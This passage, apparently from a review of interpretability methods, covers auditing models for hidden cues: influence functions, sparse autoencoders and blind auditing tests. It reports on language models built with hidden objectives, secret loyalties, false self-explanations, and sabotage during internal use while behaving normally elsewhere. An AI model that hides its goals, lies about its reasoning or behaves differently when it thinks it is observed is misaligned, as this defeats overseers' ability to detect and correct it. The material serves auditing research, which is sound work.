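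Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. For each planted cue, they trained 100 dependent and 100 sound networks on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to identify the kind of network from its explanations alone. Given maps from networks it was not trained on, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for faint noise, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better with lists of influential training examples, at 80% to 89%.

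So the information is there, at least in this simple setting. But the classifier was trained on 70 networks already known to have the same fault, and an auditor looking for an unknown cue doesn't have such a collection.

### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

An influence calculation estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for more or less. The basic formula is

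$$\Psi(\hat z, z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\hat z)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

z is the training example and ẑ is the case the auditor wants to explain. θ is the model's adjustable numbers, ℓ(z) is its error on the training example, and f(ẑ) is the behaviour of interest, such as the score for "horse". Each ∇ is a list of slopes that give the effect of a small change in each adjustable number. H describes how sharply the average training error curves as those numbers change, and therefore how much one example can change them. Removing z from the n training examples should change f(ẑ) by about −Ψ/n.

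We can check this by hand for a model that always predicts the average of its training values. Suppose there are ten values with an average of 5, and one of them is 14. If the error is half the squared difference, H is 1, the slope of f is 1 and the slope of the error is 5 − 14 = −9. Ψ is therefore 9, so removing the 14 should lower the prediction by 0.9. The other nine values average 4, so the prediction actually falls by 1.

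To rank the training examples, a program calculates Ψ for each one and sorts the results. H takes the most computation because it has a row and a column for every adjustable number. For a model with a million of them, H has a trillion entries, so researchers approximate the calculation. Agia and colleagues compressed the slopes by random projection when they chose demonstrations for the bookshelf robot. Adebayo and colleagues trained a simple linear model to imitate each network and did the calculation on that. The linear model's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's, so a ranking could partly reflect differences between the two.

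When Adebayo and colleagues started from an X-ray with the planted tag, more of the top-ranked training images had the tag for networks that depended on it than for sound networks. An auditor might well notice the repeated text. When they started from an untagged X-ray, they found no detectable difference between the two kinds of network in the rankings. The method therefore works best if the auditor starts from a case that contains the cue, which is hard to arrange when nobody suspects it.

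Influence scores can also understate the importance of a cue that many training examples share. If a thousand examples share a cue, removing any one of them changes very little, because the system still learns the same rule from the other 999. These examples can still rank near the top, but their individual scores may look unimportant.

### Switching off features inside the model

A single unit in a network rarely has a clear meaning. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are patterns across many units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds such directions without a list of concepts to look for. It learns to rebuild the first network's internal numbers, x, from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once:

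$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i$$

Each vᵢ is a feature's direction, fᵢ(x) is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. People name a feature by reading the texts that activate it. To find out whether it matters, they set it to zero and see how the output changes. When there are thousands of features, they usually estimate these changes from gradients first, which in effect makes an attribution map of the features.

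*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes the repair of a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses in written text. In its training data, gender predicted profession perfectly. A person looked through the classifier's internal features that most affected the output and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to profession.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Output matches gender | Correct profession, worst group |
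| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |

These figures come from balanced test data, where the predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about 50% of the time. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession that the classifier got wrong most often.

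This is the most encouraging result for finding an unsuspected cue, because the person only had to recognise gender as irrelevant on seeing it. Other cues would be harder to recognise. For example, a feature for the hour of a blood test could look medically sensible to someone auditing a hospital score. The language model was also tiny, with 70 million parameters. The autoencoders missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in its internal numbers, and a cue could be in that part.

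*SAEBench* (2025) turned the procedure into an automatic test of autoencoders. Its program uses a detector trained on the false cue, such as gender, to choose which features to switch off. The test therefore measures how cleanly an autoencoder isolates a known cue, which is an easier task than discovering one.

### Blind tests of auditors

A fair way to compare these methods is to hide something in a model and see whether people using them can find it. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained a language model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. The teams' methods included sparse autoencoders and analysis of the training data. But people can't repeat the test once they know the answer, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that human auditors vary in skill. Recent tests use AI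 auditors instead.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit it. These behaviours are broader than proxy cues, but in both cases an auditor doesn't know what to look for. The auditor here was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which investigated each target model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

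It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the target. This tool used another model to write many varied document openings, which the target then continued. Tools that looked inside the target raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models. One of them, which pushed the target's internal numbers towards honesty, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

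The auditor sometimes ignored good evidence from some tools, lost it among irrelevant results or failed to turn it into a hypothesis, so a stronger auditor might do better with the same tools. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded up to 86.6% of the time on models trained with documents describing the behaviour, but it helped much less on models trained with examples of it.

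Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested a case closer to the problem of proxy cues. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the facts. Some models were also trained to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. An AI auditor saw a model's decisions in ten random cases and had to predict its decisions in other cases. The table shows how often the auditor's predictions were right.

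| Extra information for the auditor | No explanation training | Truthful | False |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Best gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when the model told the truth and was slightly harmful when it did not. The gradient method helped in all three conditions, especially with identifying which facts the rule used. For models without explanation training, it raised the auditor's score from 62% to 78% on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly named facts. Neither the autoencoder nor circuit tracing, which maps the chain of internal features leading to an output, gave a reliable benefit. In a closer analysis of several methods, Zhong and colleagues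 found that most internal readings mainly reflected which fact the model was reading, whereas the gradient scores reflected whether the fact affected the decision.

These auditors could not choose their own cases, so they lost the main advantage of testing from outside. An auditor who could take one case and change each of its ten facts, one at a time, would need only 11 cases to expose a rule based on a single fact, provided each change was big enough to alter the result. Exposing a rule that combines facts would take more cases.

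Planted faults may also differ from natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary a lot with how researchers trained the models, and that it is unclear whether a tool that finds planted behaviours will find ones that arose on their own.

### Checking an internal finding, and when to skip it

A finding from inside a model is a hypothesis that should be checked by changing the input. The maps suggested that the older classifier used the source tag, and cutting the tag out and pasting it onto a car confirmed that it did. Switching off a feature is weaker evidence because, as with CW-Net's "approaching stopped vehicle", it doesn't show what raises the feature's value. An auditor who finds a feature that seems to stand for gender should change only the names and pronouns in a text and see whether the predicted profession changes.

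Outside tests are enough when the auditor already suspects a particular cue and can change it realistically. The Heidelberg dermatologists didn't need the skin classifier's weights to show that ink raised its scores, and a map highlighting the ink would have added little. Outside tests are also enough when a system has so few inputs that an auditor can vary each one and the combinations likely to matter.

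Looking inside the model is more useful when the input has too many features to vary, as a photograph does, or when the auditor doesn't know which situation brings out the fault. In a 2026 exercise, Anthropic trained three models that sabotaged work during the company's internal use but generally behaved normally elsewhere. An auditor who sent them only ordinary customers' questions would probably have seen nothing wrong. Internal evidence might point to the right setting, but the auditor would still have to recreate that setting to confirm it.
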